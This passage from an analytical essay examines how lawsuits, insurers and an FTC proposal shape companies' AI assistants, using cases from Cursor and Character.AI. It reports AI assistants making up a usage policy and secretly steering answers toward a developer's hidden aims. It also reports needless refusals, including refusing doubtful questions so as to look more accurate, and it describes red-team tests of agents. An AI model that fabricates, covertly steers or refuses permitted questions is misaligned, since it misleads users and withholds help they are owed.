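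Cursor apologised, fixed the logouts and started labelling AI-written emails. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, as saying that AI was still the "first filter" for email support. The company did not announce a ban on AI replies or a human check on each one.

There is no report of a lawsuit over Sam's email, and the company reacted within days of the complaints going viral. Publicity and lost subscriptions are enough to explain its response. The company has since relied on AI more heavily. Fisher and Hudson write in *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor* that more than 75% of its support interactions run through its own AI tool, which its support engineers use to investigate problems. In December 2025, Truell said that AI handled about 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees (Nolan, 2025,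 *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Neither account gives an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether customers now get better answers.

**Character.AI** went furthest. It announced new safety features on the day Megan Garcia's lawsuit became public in October 2024, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide helpline. In December 2024, days after two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats, its main service, for users under 18 by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours until then.

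Lawsuits preceded all three steps, so this is the strongest of the three cases for an effect of liability. But the company was also under other pressure by the time of the ban. The FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California had passed a law on them in October, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning them for minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, though a company has good reason not to cite a lawsuit it is still fighting.

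The ban resembles the blanket filter in the worked example. It stopped harmless storytelling as well as dangerous conversations. Losing the harmless storytelling had little effect on Character.AI itself, which said that minors made up less than 10% of its users. But refusing many harmless chats to prevent one dangerous one can be right when the possible harm is a child's death.

The Aesthetify clinic is a better example than any of these of liability having an effect without publicity, because it switched off its chatbot after a private warning letter. Firms seem to add human review in response to complaints more than legal claims. Goldman's article quotes Amiram Shachar, the head of a security company, on the payments firm Klarna, which abandoned a plan to replace all its human service agents after customers complained about its chatbot.

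### The missing study

Journalists reported these cases because something went badly wrong, and nobody knows how many other companies improved their assistants, tightened their filters or did nothing. No published study appears to have measured directly how liability changes what companies do with AI assistants. Such a study would need violation and refusal rates from before and after a legal change, and from comparable companies that the change did not affect. California's AB 316 is one change that could be studied this way, but operators rarely publish either rate.

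Two studies from medicine suggest a possible answer. In 1996, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared American states that had limited malpractice claims with states that had not. For elderly patients with serious heart disease, hospital spending fell by 5 to 9% where direct limits took effect, with no substantial difference in deaths or complications. Some of the care doctors had provided under the threat of lawsuits was therefore of little use to those patients.

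Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that innovation in implants fell sharply after lawsuits over faulty jaw implants reached the suppliers of the raw plastics around 1990, greatly increasing their liability risk. If a court treated a model provider as the maker of a defective component, the provider might similarly stop selling to operators in risky fields, even where its model would do more good than harm. The comparison has limits, because the plastics were a tiny part of their suppliers' business, while selling access to models is central to a provider's.

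### What insurers exclude

An operator can also pay someone else to bear the risk. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators as "sending businesses the bill" for invented answers, which is accurate for insurers in one part of the market.

A US business's general liability policy ordinarily covers bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, including defamation. It would normally cover a claim if the assistant's advice led to the guest's scald or the assistant defamed a rival. Verisk, which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to their policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for all of these harms if they arise out of generative AI, and a narrower one leaves bodily injury and property damage covered.

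The exclusions hardly matter to the customer who was told "60 days", because general liability insurance did not usually cover purely financial losses even before them. Those losses fall under professional liability insurance, which covers a business's mistakes in the services it provides. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for these policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

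Insurers worry in particular about many losses at once. They can price fire insurance because fires at different shops are mostly independent, but a single model update that misled the customers of 40 airlines could bring 40 claims in a week.

### What the new policies cover

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In spring 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm that evaluates AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market. The policy pays damages and legal costs if a customer or another third party sues over an AI tool's poor performance. According to the Financial Times, it applies only if the tool's performance falls below the level established in Armilla's initial assessment. The firm's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

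Suppose an airline's assistant answers 10,000 refund questions a year. At 95% accuracy, it gives 500 wrong answers, and the airline pays the resulting claims itself. At 85%, it gives 1,500, and the policy applies. Armilla told the newspaper that a loss like Air Canada's would have qualified if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. A chatbot that had given the same wrong answer since its launch might not have met that condition.

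The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, sells cover for AI agents and ties it to its own standard, AIUC-1. Auditors check a company's safeguards, and testers try to make its agent invent facts, leak data or take forbidden actions. The testers repeat their tests every quarter, which can reveal the effects of a change to the underlying model.

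Insurance against an AI assistant's errors can reward operators for using better assistants, since a lower error rate should mean a lower premium. If a law or a client requires operators to insure, those with few assets also find it harder to ignore the risk, because they pay the premium before anyone is hurt. But premiums are based on expected claims, so they do not reflect the harm to misled customers who never claim.

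The tests also need to include questions that the assistant should answer. An assistant that declines every doubtful question will make up very little, so an insurer that counted only wrong answers would give the operator a discount. Insurers have no obvious reason to count needless refusals, which rarely cost them anything. They have not published enough about prices or losses to show whether insured operators run better assistants or just ones that refuse more often.

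### The FTC's proposal on "suppressing accuracy"

Claims push companies to say less, but one US proposal pushes the other way. On 1 July 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, mainly to challenge state laws that, in the administration's view, force AI companies to distort truthful answers.

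The proposal applies the existing ban on deceptive business practices. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the FTC reasons that companies promote AI as a tool for solving users' problems, and so imply that it will not pursue the developer's hidden aims. A company that secretly steers answers toward such aims therefore deceives its users, unless a disclaimer is clear enough to change what they expect. Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised a previous FTC chair, notes that the theory covers what companies claim about their AI, openly or by implication. It does not make a wrong or biased answer illegal in itself.

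The FTC's examples are about political ideology, but Moriarty thinks the reasoning applies much more widely. Users might reasonably expect, for example, that an assistant recommending products is not favouring paid partners. The theory would fit well if the oven retailer's assistant had secret instructions to steer shoppers towards the most profitable ovens. It fits a needless refusal less well, because an assistant that says it cannot discuss measurements is unhelpful but open about it. A vague reply that conceals a fact, such as a neutral answer about whether a clinic's directors are specialists, comes closer to undisclosed steering.

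Opponents come from both left and right. In *Public Comment re: Federal Trade Commission Request for Public Comment*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that the FTC's precedents involved specific, measurable claims, as in hidden-fee cases, while AI companies make vague promises to be helpful. They ask how the FTC would tell deliberate steering from a hallucination. They also warn that the proposal could catch safety measures. Anthropic's Fable 5 sends some risky requests to less capable models, which steers users away from what they asked for. But Anthropic announced that practice, so it could argue that it had disclosed it, and the dispute would be about whether enough users knew.

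*In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The groups argue that it violates the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which answers are accurate. Developers make choices at every stage of training, so no neutral, "unaltered" model exists to serve as a standard. The groups compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer that satisfies the government.

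This objection is strong for questions about politics and history but much weaker for a shop's assistant, because a refund period has a correct answer. The groups accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the comments from Cato and the three groups date from 31 July to 4 August. The FTC seems not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC intends to enforce existing law and would not bind courts. It also would not give the shopper with the 60 cm gap a claim of her own, because only the FTC can enforce the federal ban.
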